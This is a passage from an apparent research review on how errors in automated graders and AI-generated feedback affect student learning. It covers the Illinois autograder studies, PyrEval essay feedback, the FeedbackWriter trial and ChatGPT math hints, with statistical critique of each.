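On the Illinois questions, newer methods brought little improvement at first. *Evaluating AI models for Autograding Explain in Plain English Questions* (2025) compared graders ranging from the old word-pair model to GPT-4 on 3,064 answers. Most of the useful ones were 86% to 88% accurate. GPT-4 dates from 2023, and current systems can do better, at least on other tasks. In *Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System* (2026), 95.0% of the feedback items on handwritten university exams were accurate. At that rate, a course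 with 600 students and ten questions a week would still produce about 300 faulty items weekly.

### Extra attempts and appeals

The group first used the grader on an exam in autumn 2019 and tried two ways of protecting students from false rejections. Azad, Chen and colleagues (2020) report in *Strategies for Deploying Unreliable AI Graders in High-Transparency High-Stakes Exams* that neither worked quite as hoped.

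The first was to allow three attempts. Every student whose right answer the grader had rejected on the first attempt got credit by the third. But students who did not know the answer also used the extra attempts, often to try a completely different answer. Among students who never gave a right answer, the share who got credit rose from 14.9% after one attempt to 32.9% after three.

The second was an appeal to a human grader. Of the 203 students whom the grader had marked wrong, 69 appealed, and four of them were right. Of the 134 who did not appeal, three were right. The difference is too small to distinguish from chance, so students who had seen the model answers apparently still could not tell a false rejection from a deserved one. (There were few false rejections left to find, because students had already had three attempts.)

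### What students believed about it

In *Attitudes Surrounding an Imperfect AI Autograder*, Hsu, Li and colleagues (2021) surveyed 49 students and interviewed 22 at the end of the spring 2020 course. They asked the students to estimate four error figures.

| | Students' average estimate | Actual figure |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers that the grader rejects | 48% | 10% |
| Wrong answers that the grader accepts | 17% | 15% |
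| Rejections that are deserved | 55% | 94% |
| Acceptances that are deserved | 85% | 76% |

Students thought false rejections were almost five times as common as they were. Their average estimate for false acceptances seems accurate, but individual estimates varied a lot. About 30% of survey participants put the rate at zero, and 19 of the 22 interviewees had never considered that the grader might accept a wrong answer.

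The third row probably matters most for learning, because students who doubt an "incorrect" verdict have a ready excuse not to look for a mistake. Students who read "incorrect" thought the grader was only slightly more than 50% likely to be right, but those verdicts were right 94% of the time.

Hsu and colleagues suggest three reasons for the overestimate. People quickly lose trust in an algorithm after seeing it fail, the course forum was full of complaints, and students may mistake correct rejections for false ones. The appeals on the 2019 exam fit the third reason well.

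Each additional ten percentage points in a student's estimate of the false-rejection rate was associated with roughly 30% lower odds of calling the grading fair and about a third lower odds of being satisfied with it on exams. Estimates were not clearly linked to satisfaction on homework, where students could try as often as they liked. These are correlations in a small sample, and students who were already annoyed may have guessed higher. Women made up 70% of the sample but 46% of the course, and few participants described themselves as below average.

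Some of the dissatisfaction was about a harm the course had already dealt with. Staff rechecked every exam answer the grader had rejected, whether or not the student appealed, but had not announced this. When interviewers raised false acceptances, 13 of the 22 interviewees thought it unfair that others would get unearned credit, and six thought these errors could mislead the students who received them.

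More than three-quarters of participants thought the grader looked for keywords. That is roughly true, but few realised that it had learned from earlier students' answers or that some words counted against an answer. Half of the interviewees said technical terms scored better than everyday words, and four tried to memorise model answers or their keywords. One wrote long answers to include as many keywords as possible, although longer answers usually scored lower. An accuracy figure doesn't measure any of this. If students write for the grader, their answers become weaker evidence of what they understand, even when the grader marks every one correctly.

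### An experiment with fixed marks

Two years later, the group measured how the errors affected learning. For *Am I Wrong, or Is the Autograder Wrong?*, Li, Hsu and colleagues (2023) recruited students from the autumn 2021 course. Forty completed an online survey and 30 were interviewed; the analysis covers 36 of the survey respondents and 29 of the interviewees. *The Effect of Transparency on Students' Perceptions of AI Graders* cites this experiment as evidence of the harm done by false acceptances.

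Researchers can't measure such harm by assigning false acceptances to students at random. They control the mark, but a false acceptance also requires a wrong answer, and they can't ethically or realistically make a student write one. Comparing students who received false acceptances with everyone else would be misleading, because students who write wrong answers know less on average and would do worse on a later test whatever mark they had seen.

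Li and colleagues therefore fixed the marks on four practice questions, so that two were always marked right and two always wrong, whatever the student wrote. The real grader marked the rest, two questions in the survey and four in the interviews. The researchers then compared false acceptances with deserved rejections, and false rejections with deserved acceptances, so that each comparison involved only wrong answers or only right ones.

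Along with the mark, every student saw model answers and, for harder code, a labelled diagram. A student whose wrong answer was marked correct therefore had the information needed to discover the mistake. After the practice questions, students took a post-test with a matched version of each one. In seven of the eight pairs, the researchers reversed an operator, for instance from "less than" to "greater than", and in the eighth they changed a test for even numbers into a test for odd ones. The post-test gave no feedback, and students earned 25 cents for each right answer.

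The researchers also recorded how many seconds each student spent on the feedback and whether the student judged the practice answer correctly. Interviewers asked for this judgment after every question, while survey participants had a button for reporting that the grader might have made a mistake. At the end, all participants received human grades and learned which marks had been fixed.

### The causal diagram and the regressions

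Because the errors were not random, the researchers had to decide which differences between students to adjust for. Before collecting data, they drew a causal diagram, with an arrow from one factor to another if the first might influence the second. The diagram had arrows from the grader's decision to the time spent on feedback, the student's view of the answer and the post-test result. It also had an arrow from time spent to the student's view, and arrows from both to the post-test result.

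They also included factors that might distort the comparison. A student's confidence, for example, could affect both the chance of answering correctly and the attention paid to feedback. The same was true of the individual student, the question and its position in the sequence. Other factors, including trust in the grader, English proficiency and the perceived value of the exercises, might affect what students did with the feedback. Expected course grade and the setting (survey or interview) could change the size of any effect.

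The diagram shows that a model estimating the total effect of a false acceptance on the post-test should adjust for confidence but not for reading time. A false acceptance may reduce learning by making students stop reading, and adjusting for reading time would hide that part of the effect. Three of the five regressions estimated total effects in this way, and the other two separated the routes by which a false acceptance affects the post-test.

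All five were Bayesian regressions, which start with a range of plausible effect sizes and revise it using the data. Here, the starting range treated very large effects as unlikely. Li and colleagues counted an effect as real if the narrowest interval containing 94% of the revised probability excluded zero. The data were 448 pairs of practice and post-test answers, 216 from the survey and 232 from the interviews.

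Adjustment only removes the influence of factors that somebody has thought of and measured. A stricter version of the design would draw at random, separately for each student, which questions receive fixed marks. Among the wrong answers to any one question, chance alone would then decide which ones the student saw marked right. (The same group later planted errors in a chatbot instead.)

### Post-test results

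The model predicted these chances of a right post-test answer:

| Error and setting | If the mark is correct | If the mark is an error | Loss, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| False acceptance, survey | 37.2% | 16.3% | 20.9 |
| False acceptance, interview | 40.3% | 28.8% | 11.5 |
| False rejection, survey | 67.0% | 36.3% | 30.7 |
| False rejection, interview | 67.1% | 61.7% | 5.4 (not significant) |

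False acceptances reduced learning in both settings, and in the survey they more than halved the chance of success. False rejections reduced learning only in the survey. In the interviews, the model's average odds ratio for false rejections was 1.01, or almost no change, so the 5.4-point loss there may well be noise.

In the survey, a false rejection caused a larger loss of learning than a false acceptance, and this loss is what matters when choosing between graders. Li and colleagues emphasise that students did worst after false acceptances, which is true in both settings, but those students had started with a wrong answer and would have done fairly badly anyway.

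The two errors also led to different mistakes. Of the wrong post-test answers that followed a false acceptance, 60% repeated the original mistake or added to it. Of the 23 that followed a false rejection, 22 came from students who had understood the code. The students had usually reworded a good answer until it was too vague. After a false rejection, one interviewee concluded from the model answers that the words "from list x" were unnecessary. The course required that kind of detail, and the interviewee got the matching post-test question wrong for leaving it out.

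The post-test marked answers only right or wrong, so students lost the same credit for misunderstanding the code as for phrasing a sentence badly. If it had scored only understanding, the learning loss from false rejections would almost certainly have been much smaller.

### Why students miss a false acceptance

Part of the explanation is that students spent less time on the feedback when the grader wrongly accepted their answer than when it correctly rejected one, about 32% less in the survey and 20% less in the interviews. The less time they spent, the less likely they were to notice the error. One interviewee usually skipped the model answers and would otherwise have thought, "Okay, sweet, I'm right."

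The reduction in the survey was only about 1.4 seconds, from an average of 4.8. Few people can compare their answer with several model answers in 4.8 seconds, so even students whose answers were rightly rejected were mostly glancing at the feedback.

Reading time explains only part of the effect, because students were also reluctant to give up a favourable mark. In the interviews, the predicted chance that students would recognise a wrong answer as wrong was 73% when the grader had correctly rejected it and 37% when the grader had wrongly accepted it. In the survey, the figures were 75% and 20%. Most of this difference remained after controlling for time spent on the feedback. Many interviewees read the model answers and called their own "similar", often because the wording overlapped even though the meaning did not.

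Students who realised that their accepted answer was wrong had higher odds of a right post-test answer than those who didn't, by a factor of 2.7 in the interviews and 3.5 in the survey. Students who wrongly believed their answer was right did worse if the grader had accepted it than if it had rejected it. Perhaps a rejection leaves students with some doubt even when they don't believe it.

The survey evidence on noticing is less reliable than the rest. Seventeen of the 36 participants admitted they had not reported every error they saw. The researchers excluded these 17 from the three models that used this measure, which reduced the survey data from 216 pairs to 114.

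Students can have the same difficulty with longer feedback from a language model. In *Developing an LLM-Based Feedback System Grounded in Evidence-Centered Design* (2025), two human raters found the feedback on physics problems correct in 51 of 64 cases. The average rating for correctness was 4.3 among students who received correct feedback and 4.0 among the nine who received incorrect feedback. With a group that small, the study could have missed a moderate difference, but the students clearly did not see the errors as glaring.

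False rejections worked differently, making students spend more time on the feedback (133% more in the survey and 34% more in the interviews) and leading many to conclude that a right answer was wrong. Yet neither effect accounted for the loss in the survey. Li and colleagues suspect that having to explain their thinking aloud protected students in the interviews. That is plausible, since prompting people to reflect is well known to help them learn. But the interviews were also longer, averaging 80 minutes against 23 for a typical survey, and students had chosen which one to join.

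### Stronger students lost more

In the survey, false acceptances lowered predicted success by more points among stronger students than weaker ones, although the researchers had expected errors to hurt weaker students most. For students who expected an A, about two-thirds of the sample, predicted success fell from 45% to 19%, a loss of 26 points. For those who expected a B or C, it fell from 24% to 11%, a loss of 13. The researchers found no such difference in the interviews or for false rejections.

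This is partly arithmetic, since a group that starts at 24% can't lose 26 points, and both groups lost a little more than half of what they started with. But stronger students were also worse at noticing false acceptances, detecting 18% of them in the survey compared with 28% for weaker students. Li and colleagues think the stronger students were more confident in their answers and so more ready to believe a favourable mark.

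When stronger students noticed an error, they gained more from it than weaker students did. One interviewee got every question wrong in both rounds. This student had read the model answers and knew they differed from their own, but understood little of them. Better error detection would not have helped this student much, because the feedback did not explain enough.

### Weighing the errors by the learning they cost

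With a loss per error, an evaluator can compare graders by more than accuracy. If a grader makes A false acceptances and R false rejections, and each costs *a* and *r* in expected post-test success, then

expected loss = A × *a* + R × *r*.

Suppose two graders each make 130 errors in 1,000 answers, so both are 87% accurate. The first makes 100 false acceptances and 30 false rejections, and the second makes 30 false acceptances and 100 false rejections. The first grader's error counts are close to those of the Illinois grader, which made 101 false acceptances and 29 false rejections in 1,140 answers on the autumn 2019 exam.

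| | First grader | Second grader |
|---|---|---|
| False acceptances | 100 | 30 |
| False rejections | 30 | 100 |
| Right post-test answers lost, by the survey figures | 30.1 | 37.0 |
| Right post-test answers lost, by the interview figures | 13.1 | 8.9 |
| The same, if false rejections cost nothing in interviews | 11.5 | 3.5 |

The two graders are equally accurate, but which one is better depends on whether students had someone to explain their thinking to. By the survey figures, the first is better, with about 30 lost answers (100 × 0.209 + 30 × 0.307) against 37 for the second. By the interview figures, the second is better, and its lead grows if the statistically insignificant 5.4-point loss is really zero.

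The formula also shows how many extra false acceptances are worth tolerating to avoid one false rejection: up to about 1.5 by the survey figures (0.307 / 0.209), but only about 0.5 by the interview figures. The 2019 exam, which allowed three attempts, provides a rough test. For 100 students who knew the answer and 100 who did not, going from one attempt to three would prevent four or five false rejections and add about 18 false acceptances. That is about four extra false acceptances for each false rejection avoided, which is too many for learning by either set of figures, though the extra attempts may have kept the students calmer.

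However, the survey ranking is uncertain because it depends on a gap of about ten points between the two losses. The survey contained only 19 false rejections, six of them followed by a right post-test answer. The standard error on six out of 19 is about 11 points, which is larger than the gap. The survey is good evidence that false rejections can reduce learning, but weak evidence that they reduce it more than false acceptances do.

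### Which error to reduce

Li and colleagues advise instructors to reduce false acceptances, even if that means more false rejections, when the main aim is mastery of the material and little credit is at stake. They argue that false rejections left students' understanding of the code intact, while false acceptances often kept students from correcting their misunderstandings. They also think false rejections are easier to remedy, because asking students to reflect on a rejection is good teaching anyway, whereas students are not inclined to study feedback on an answer marked right. Finally, Hsu and colleagues had found students more tolerant of false rejections on homework than on exams.

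The course's instructor had done the opposite, tuning the grader to avoid false rejections. (The 2023 paper describes this as reducing false positives, but the context and the 2021 paper make clear that it meant reducing false negatives.) Students complained loudly about false rejections and hardly knew about false acceptances, so an instructor guided by complaints would naturally have chosen that setting.

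The advice is sound if the goal is for students to understand the code. It is weaker if they also need to learn to explain it precisely, because the survey showed a large loss of learning in that skill and resembled homework more closely than the interviews did. The real homework allowed unlimited attempts, so a student with a false rejection would try again and see more model answers, while a student with a false acceptance would get the point and move on. False acceptances are therefore probably more harmful on homework, but the study could not measure this because neither the survey nor the interviews allowed a second attempt.

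The balance may be different on exams, where false rejections take points from students and seem to cause more resentment. Even there, people can recheck rejected answers, as in the Illinois course, and restore the points without making the grader more lenient.

For students who are marked right, Li and colleagues propose showing which requirement the grader marked as met, such as naming the input list, rather than just "correct". A student who had not named the list might then notice the grader's error. For students who are marked wrong, they suggest a checklist of what a right answer must contain. The study tested neither idea.

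The learning lost per error may differ in other systems. All participants came from one course and took the post-test minutes after the feedback, so the study can't show whether the losses lasted or affected students' ability to write programs. The fixed marks also produced errors that the real grader might never have made. When a real grader accepts a wrong answer, that answer usually contains the right words and is close to a good one, whereas a question that is always marked right accepts any mistake. A student may notice a gross error more easily than a subtle one, but may also lose more by missing it.

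An evaluator with a different grader would therefore do better to repeat the survey with more participants than to reuse its results. Reducing the standard error on success after a false rejection to five percentage points would have required nearly 90 such cases instead of 19. At this survey's rate of such cases per student, that means about 160 students, or roughly a quarter of the class.

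## Feedback on student writing: which errors students act on

Researchers can compare students' essays before and after feedback to see which comments the students acted on, including incorrect ones. Sadhana Puntambekar, Rebecca Passonneau and their colleagues did this with eighth-grade science classes in the American Midwest. The students ran simulated roller-coaster experiments and wrote essays explaining the physics behind their own designs. A program called PyrEval checked the essays for six ideas, such as that a higher first drop gives the car more potential energy. The students then revised their essays.

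### How PyrEval decides whether an idea is present

Sheikhi Karizaki, Gnesdilow and colleagues, in *How Well Can You Articulate that Idea?*, explain the method. PyrEval splits an essay into clauses and turns each clause into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Clauses with similar meanings should have vectors that point in similar directions, which cosine similarity measures for two vectors *a* and *b*:

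similarity = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|)

The result is 1 when the vectors point the same way and close to 0 when they are unrelated.

The standard comes from five good student essays, which the researchers edited. Each of the six ideas is a group of five vectors, one from each essay. A clause is a candidate for an idea if its similarity to that idea's group is at least 0.55. Because a clause can be a candidate for several ideas, an algorithm then searches for the combination of matches with the highest total weight. Every match adds to the total, so PyrEval tends to report ideas as present.

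The feedback system has more chances to make mistakes when writing is unclear. A clear clause about the law of conservation of energy was similar only to the right idea (0.71). A garbled clause about an object having more energy at the top of the drop was similar to both the idea about height (0.63) and the idea about mass (0.57).

Students saw a checklist with a green tick for each idea that PyrEval had found and an orange question mark for each that it had not. A column headed "My Confidence" showed roughly how accurate PyrEval was on each idea. Those figures came from 39 earlier essays and did not match its accuracy in class well. For the idea that potential energy turns into kinetic energy on the way down, accuracy was 82% on the earlier essays but 57% on the new first drafts. For the idea that the first drop must be higher than the next hill, it rose from 72% to 87%. The earlier figures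 ranked these two ideas in the wrong order. This matters if students rely on the column, which they may well do. Kim, Puntambekar and colleagues found that high- and medium-accuracy feedback predicted how much the essays improved.

### Errors in the first drafts

For *Potential Pitfalls of False Positives* (2024), Dey, Gnesdilow and colleagues randomly chose 60 of 238 students and checked all 360 judgements on their first drafts. The paper reports 91 errors and 105 ideas marked missing, and the other counts can be calculated from these.

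| | Idea really present | Idea really missing |
|---|---|---|
| PyrEval reported it present | 188 | 67 |
| PyrEval reported it missing | 24 | 81 |

PyrEval was 75% accurate. It rejected 11% of the ideas that students had included (false rejections) and gave a green tick to 45% of the ideas that were missing (false acceptances).

PyrEval caught only 81 of the 148 missing ideas in the same drafts, or 55%. Sheikhi Karizaki and colleagues report a "negative accuracy" of 77% and equate it with specificity, the share of missing ideas that a system catches. But 77% is the share of PyrEval's "missing" verdicts that were right (81 of 105). An evaluator who read it as specificity would put the false-acceptance rate at 23% instead of 45%.

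Weaker writers did not clearly receive worse feedback. *The Impact of Middle School Students' Writing Quality* (Gnesdilow, Dey and colleagues) tested eight features of the same essays, including sentence length and cohesion, and found that together they did not significantly predict the number of errors. However, sixty students are too few to rule out a modest link, and *Examining the Effect of Automated Assessments and Feedback* (Puntambekar, Dey and colleagues, 2023) reports that an earlier version of PyrEval had trouble with sentences of more than 25 words.

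### What students did about them

The researchers compared the drafts sentence by sentence and recorded which idea each change concerned.

| Feedback on the idea | Cases | Cases where the student revised it |
|---|---|---|
| False acceptance | 67 | 15 (22%) |
| False rejection | 24 | 22 (92%) |
| Deserved rejection | 81 | about 58 (72%) |

Students acted on false rejections at least as readily as on deserved ones. That makes sense, because restating an idea is easier than supplying one you don't know, though 24 cases are too few to be sure of the difference. The gap between the two kinds of error is much larger. After adjusting for teacher and first-draft score, the odds that a student acted on a false acceptance were about 97% lower than for a false rejection. (The paper says 99%, but its odds ratio of 0.026 gives 97%.)

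Even the 22% may overstate how many false acceptances students noticed, because some of the 15 revisions may have been routine editing. Students also edit passages with a green tick, and the paper doesn't report how often they revised the 188 ideas PyrEval correctly found.

Students who acted on a false rejection rewrote an idea that was already in the essay. The study did not measure how long this took or whether the new version was better. Some of these rewrites may have been useful, since PyrEval has more trouble with unclear statements. Students who received a false acceptance were not prompted to add what was missing, and they had no way of knowing this. Dey and colleagues tested whether this reduced learning among the 34 students who had received a false acceptance and taken both physics tests. Students who ignored more of these errors scored slightly lower on the post-test. The difference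 between ignoring all and ignoring none was about 0.6 points out of 11, which could easily be chance (p = 0.34). The test was multiple-choice and covered a whole unit of lessons, so it was unlikely to detect the effect of one missing sentence in an essay.

The revised drafts show more clearly what happened to the ideas that PyrEval had wrongly passed. The counts below combine the average score that Gnesdilow and colleagues report with the accuracy rates from Sheikhi Karizaki and colleagues.

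| | First drafts | Revised drafts |
|---|---|---|
| Ideas really present | 212 | 262 |
| Ideas that PyrEval reported present | 255 | 313 |
| Ideas really missing | 148 | 98 |
| Missing ideas that PyrEval passed | 67 (45%) | 72 (73%) |

The overall error rate rose only from 25% to 26%, but the false-acceptance rate rose to 73%. Students had mostly added the missing ideas that PyrEval detected, so most of the remaining gaps were ones it failed to detect. Another round of the same feedback would have pointed to only 26 of the 98 remaining gaps. An evaluator who tests a system only on first drafts will therefore overestimate how useful it is for repeated revision.

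The essays improved, gaining about 50 ideas in total. PyrEval measured a gain of 58, about a sixth too high. The study had no control group, and the students also did a peer-editing exercise before revising, so not all of the improvement can be attributed to the feedback.

Students also seem to like lenient feedback. In *Factors Influencing Students' Perceptions of Automated Feedback and Their Impact on Revision*, a follow-up with 339 students, Dey, Gnesdilow and colleagues found that each additional idea PyrEval reported as present was associated with a slightly better opinion of the feedback and 24% lower odds of a substantive revision. Students with more ideas had less to add, and the study did not separate ideas PyrEval credited correctly from those it credited by mistake. But student ratings, like the complaints in the Illinois course, could lead a developer to make feedback more lenient.

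### AI suggestions that go through a teaching assistant

With FeedbackWriter, a language model drafts the feedback and a teaching assistant decides what the student sees, whereas PyrEval's judgements went straight to students. *AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions* (Lu, Ju and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of FeedbackWriter in early 2025 with 354 students and 11 teaching assistants in an introductory economics course at the University of Michigan. The students wrote two essays applying economic concepts to real problems and revised each one after feedback.

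For each item in the marking scheme, GPT-4o finds the relevant sentences and judges whether the essay meets the requirement. It then drafts praise if the essay does, or a question that hints at the gap without giving the answer if it doesn't. The assistant can reverse the judgement, use or edit the draft, choose a stock comment from earlier semesters, or write a new one. The comment box starts empty, so nothing reaches the student by default.

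The researchers randomly assigned assistants, along with their class sections, to work with or without AI suggestions on the first essay, then swapped the groups for the second. Assistants without suggestions had the same layout, marking scheme and stock comments. Eleven sections are not many to randomise, but the swap meant that every assistant worked both with and without suggestions.

Average scores rose from 47% on the first draft to 69% on the final draft with AI suggestions, and from 50% to 67% without them. After adjustment, the AI group's final drafts scored 5 percentage points higher, or about two more items in the marking scheme. The paper gives the effect as 0.50 standard deviations, but final scores had a standard deviation of 17 points, so a 5-point difference is closer to 0.3. The suggestions did not save the assistants any time.

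### What the assistants changed and what they missed

Assistants kept 88.7% of the model's roughly 24,000 judgements and reversed the rest. Of the 6,121 comments they sent, 3,141 began as AI drafts and 1,348 as stock comments, and they edited 806 of these after inserting them. The model had drafted a comment for every item, so assistants used about one draft in eight.

Assistants reversed 4.7 judgements per first draft on the first essay and 0.7 on the second. Lu and colleagues attribute the drop to a clearer marking scheme for the second essay. The assistants may also have checked its drafts less carefully, but this can't be determined from the logs.

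About 2.4% of the comments written with AI suggestions were inaccurate, compared with 4.0% of those written without. These figures don't include missing ideas that the model failed to flag and the assistant then left without a comment. There were probably some of these, because when an expert rechecked 2,100 of the pipeline's judgements on a sample of essays, 15.4% were wrong, a larger share than assistants reversed.

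The assistants found the model stricter than they were and preferred that. One explained that if the model wrongly approved something, "I might skip over something." The eighth-graders similarly overlooked errors that had been given green ticks.

### Correct comments and better revisions

An evaluator could judge writing feedback by whether it is correct or by whether the essays improve. In the Michigan trial, the two groups' comments were almost equally accurate (97.6% and 96.0%), so accuracy probably explains little of the difference in revisions. A likelier reason is that students in the AI group got more comments, about 11 instead of 7 on the first draft of the first essay and 15 instead of 7.5 on the second. A larger share of their comments was also specific enough to act on (89% against 76%). A language model rated how specific the comments were, and its ratings agreed closely with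 those of researchers who did not know which group a comment came from. Such agreement is not guaranteed, since *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* (Chen, Haldar and colleagues, 2026) found that a model rated its own feedback more favourably than human experts did.

Comments can also be correct but unhelpful. A marking scheme required students to describe almond milk and its alternatives as "substitutes in consumption", and one student wrote only "substitutes". The AI draft asked the student to explore the relationship between the products further, but a student who had written "substitutes" could reasonably think they had already done so. The assistant added, "What kind of substitutes are they?" An accuracy check would pass both versions, but only the second points to the missing words.

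Many students don't improve their work after feedback. *Nonengagement and unsuccessful engagement with feedback in lower secondary education* reports that, of 937 German pupils who received automated feedback on their writing, 20% changed nothing and 47% did not improve. Evaluators would miss this if they measured only the accuracy of the feedback and not the quality of the revisions.

But revision quality is also a flawed measure, because a student can improve an essay by copying the feedback. One Michigan assistant, working without AI, told a student that the policy would reduce the quantity of water demanded, not the demand for water. The student could have pasted that into the essay without understanding the distinction.

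The scoring is also a concern, because the same GPT-4o pipeline drafted the suggestions and scored the essays. If it wrongly marked an idea as missing and the student restated the idea in words it could detect, the score would rise even though the essay was no better. Lu and colleagues reply that students wrote the essays themselves and that the AI comments did not contain the answers. They also found that newer models agreed with the expert about as often as GPT-4o did, but they don't report whether the scorer made the same errors in both groups.

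The PyrEval figures give a rough idea of how much this could matter. If the Michigan scorer overstated the AI group's gain by a sixth, as PyrEval did, and did not overstate the other group's, about three of the five points would disappear. That assumption is pessimistic, but having a few hundred essays scored by people who don't know which group wrote each one would settle the question.

### Whether students write better without help

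Neither study tested students on a later essay written without feedback. The Michigan students could take a quiz on the economic concepts the day after the final draft was due, and the AI suggestions made no detectable difference to their scores (−0.7 percentage points, p = 0.31). The raw averages were 59% with suggestions and 56% without, but the second quiz was much harder and made up a larger share of the results without suggestions, which alone would produce a gap of about three points. The analysis also adjusted for the quality of the final draft. This can't have hidden much learning, because a draft five points better went with only about half a point more on the quiz.

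An older trial did include a new essay. In *Using LLMs to bring evidence-based feedback into the classroom*, Meyer, Jansen and colleagues (2024) had 459 secondary students of English revise an essay with or without feedback from GPT-3.5. The feedback improved the revision by 0.19 standard deviations. Chen and colleagues report that the difference on a second essay, about a different topic, was 0.13 and not significant (p = 0.26). That result is compatible with no lasting benefit or with one as large as the improvement in the revision.

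The Michigan trial has the data needed for a similar test. Students wrote the first draft of their second essay before receiving feedback on it, and about half of them had received AI-assisted comments on the first essay. Comparing the two groups' drafts would show whether the earlier help had carried over, but the paper does not report this comparison.

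## Mathematics hints with known error rates

Researchers can control the error rate in mathematics hints, which they could not do with the feedback in the writing studies. Most mathematics problems have one right answer, so someone can check each hint before a learner sees it. Researchers can then remove the wrong hints, or show them on purpose and measure the effect on learners.

### Errors in ChatGPT's hints

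Pardos and Bhandari (2024), in *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, tested whether ChatGPT could do the work of the student tutors who write hints for OATutor, an open-source tutoring program. They gave the December 2022 version of ChatGPT problems from free textbooks on elementary, intermediate and college algebra and on statistics, and used each reply, usually a full worked solution, as the hint. Six undergraduates checked every hint for wrong answers, wrong working and inappropriate language.

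The six raters rejected an average of 24 of the 75 hints, or 32%. (The paper's breakdown by subject adds up to 23 of 74.) Intermediate algebra was worst, with 7 of 15 hints rejected, and elementary algebra was best, with 6 of 24. Every rejected hint had both a wrong answer and wrong working. The raters' kappa was at least 0.86 in each subject, so the expert standard is much more reliable here than it was for pupils' drawings or programming assignments.

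Checking a hint took about 38 seconds, whereas writing the hints for one problem and entering the problem into a simple tutoring program takes a person 11 to 25 minutes. At 38 seconds each, one person could check the hints for 1,000 problems in under 11 hours. This is feasible because every learner who asks for help with a problem sees the same hint. A system that comments on each student's own answer, as GPT-4 did in Munich, produces new text every time, so nobody can check it all in advance.

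### The most common of ten answers

Pardos and Bhandari also tried to reduce errors without a human checker by using self-consistency, or majority voting over samples. They asked ChatGPT for ten solutions to each problem, grouped them by final answer and kept the largest group, breaking ties at random.

Voting helps if the model is right more often than it makes any one particular mistake. Suppose that on a certain problem the model wavers between the right answer and a single wrong one. The binomial distribution then gives these error rates:

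| Chance that one sample is right | Error with one sample | Error after voting among ten |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 30% | 10% |
| 40% | 60% | 73% |

In the last row, voting makes things worse because the model gives the same wrong answer more often than the right one, and that answer is more likely to win a vote of ten samples than to appear in a single sample. If the wrong answers were scattered over many values, the right answer could still win with 40% of the votes.

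In the study, voting cut the error rate to 0% in elementary algebra and 2% in each of the other algebra courses, but only to 13% in statistics. There were 24 statistics problems, so 13% is about three. On each of those, ChatGPT usually gave the same wrong answer, so taking 100 samples instead of ten would probably not have corrected it.

The method also needs a final answer to compare. If a hint reaches the right answer through a faulty step, voting would miss the error. In this set, wrong working always came with a wrong answer, but an evaluator can't assume the same will hold for another model. There is no obvious way to count votes on open comments about an essay.

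The 32% figure is now out of date. According to Respan (2026), a software vendor, leading models score 99% on GSM8K, a benchmark of school word problems, although they still make measurable errors on GSM8K-Platinum, a corrected version. A current model will seldom give a wrong final answer to a textbook algebra problem, with or without voting.

However, a benchmark score measures only how well a model solves problems. *Beyond Final Answers* (2025) rightly treats the accuracy of a model's algebra solutions separately from the accuracy of its hints and feedback. In Munich, language models misjudged students' work even when they had the lecturers' answers, and in the truss study they did so even on problems they had solved themselves. An evaluator should expect such errors to persist even when models no longer get final answers wrong. No More Marking points out that a language-model tutor also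 has to compete with textbooks and older tutoring systems, whose error rates are at or close to zero.

### What learners gained from correct hints

For the learning experiment, Pardos and Bhandari recruited adults through Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. They first discarded every problem for which ChatGPT's hint was wrong. Each participant then answered three questions, practised on five others and answered the first three again. During practice, one group could see ChatGPT's hints, one could see the tutors' hints, and one had no hints. The program told all three groups whether their practice answers were right and gave them the correct answer to copy if they asked.

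| Group | Learners | Pre-test | Post-test | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's hints | 98 | 43.5% | 60.5% | 17.0 |
| Tutors' hints | 86 | 53.5% | 65.1% | 11.6 |
| No hints | 90 | 55.2% | 57.0% | 1.9 |

The ChatGPT group gained significantly more than the group without hints (p = 0.011), while the tutor group's advantage over the group without hints just missed significance (p = 0.087). The difference in gains between the ChatGPT and tutor groups could easily be due to chance (p = 0.42). Participants with ChatGPT's hints started lower than those with tutors' hints in all four subjects, which left them more room to improve, and finished lower in two. In a pilot with 77 people, the same researchers found the tutors' hints significantly better. Together, the two studies give no good reason to prefer either source, provided that somebody has removed the incorrect hints.

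Readers can easily miss that condition because the paper reports a 32% error rate alongside a large learning gain. Participants saw none of the incorrect hints. The gain shows what correct hints from ChatGPT can do, but not what would have happened if Pardos and Bhandari had also used the incorrect ones.

The Hechinger Report, an education news outlet, also questioned how much real students would use such a tutor. Even among adults paid to take part, 120 of 394 did not finish, and the analysis excluded them.

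### A trial with feedback that was always wrong

In 2025, Steinbach and colleagues, including Pardos and Bhandari, ran the missing test in *When LLMs Hallucinate*. They randomly assigned 252 learners to four groups and had them work on twelve mathematics problems covering three learning objectives. One group received only accurate feedback from a language model. Half of the second group's feedback contained errors, as did all of the third group's. The fourth group received no feedback. The researchers preregistered the trial, filing their plan before they collected the data.

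Each lesson used the same two questions for its pre-test and post-test. The researchers also measured confusion and time on task, and asked learners how accurate and useful the feedback was.

| Feedback | Significant gain from pre-test to post-test | Significant differences from no feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | Yes | Larger gain |
| Wrong half the time | None reported | None reported |
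| Always wrong | Yes | Larger gain, more confusion, more time |
| None | None reported | |

Learners whose feedback was always wrong learned more than learners who received no feedback, but they were also more confused and took longer. Learners judged the feedback to be less accurate when it contained more errors, and those with more prior knowledge were better at recognising wrong feedback.

Both groups did better than the group without feedback, but that is a low standard and does not mean that wrong feedback was as good as right feedback. The abstract gives neither the size of the gains nor a test of whether the two groups did equally well.

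The results also don't show that half-wrong feedback is worse than wholly wrong feedback, because one gain can be significant and another not when the two are nearly the same size. With about 63 learners in each group, a comparison of two groups has roughly an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.5 standard deviations, but only about a 40% chance of detecting a difference of 0.3. The half-wrong group may have learned somewhat less than the others, or the trial may have failed to detect its gain.

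That uncertainty is unfortunate, because the half-wrong group is the most realistic of the three that received feedback. Every system in use gives both right and wrong feedback, usually with far fewer errors than 50%. The trial had no group with an error rate of 5% or 10%.

### Why learners might gain from wrong feedback

Steinbach and colleagues suggest that learners detected the errors and so spent more time on the feedback and thought harder about it. This fits the longer times, the confusion and the low ratings for accuracy. It could also explain a weaker result in the half-wrong group, if there was one, because learners may soon learn to check all their feedback if it is always wrong, but they have no simple rule to follow if it is right half the time.

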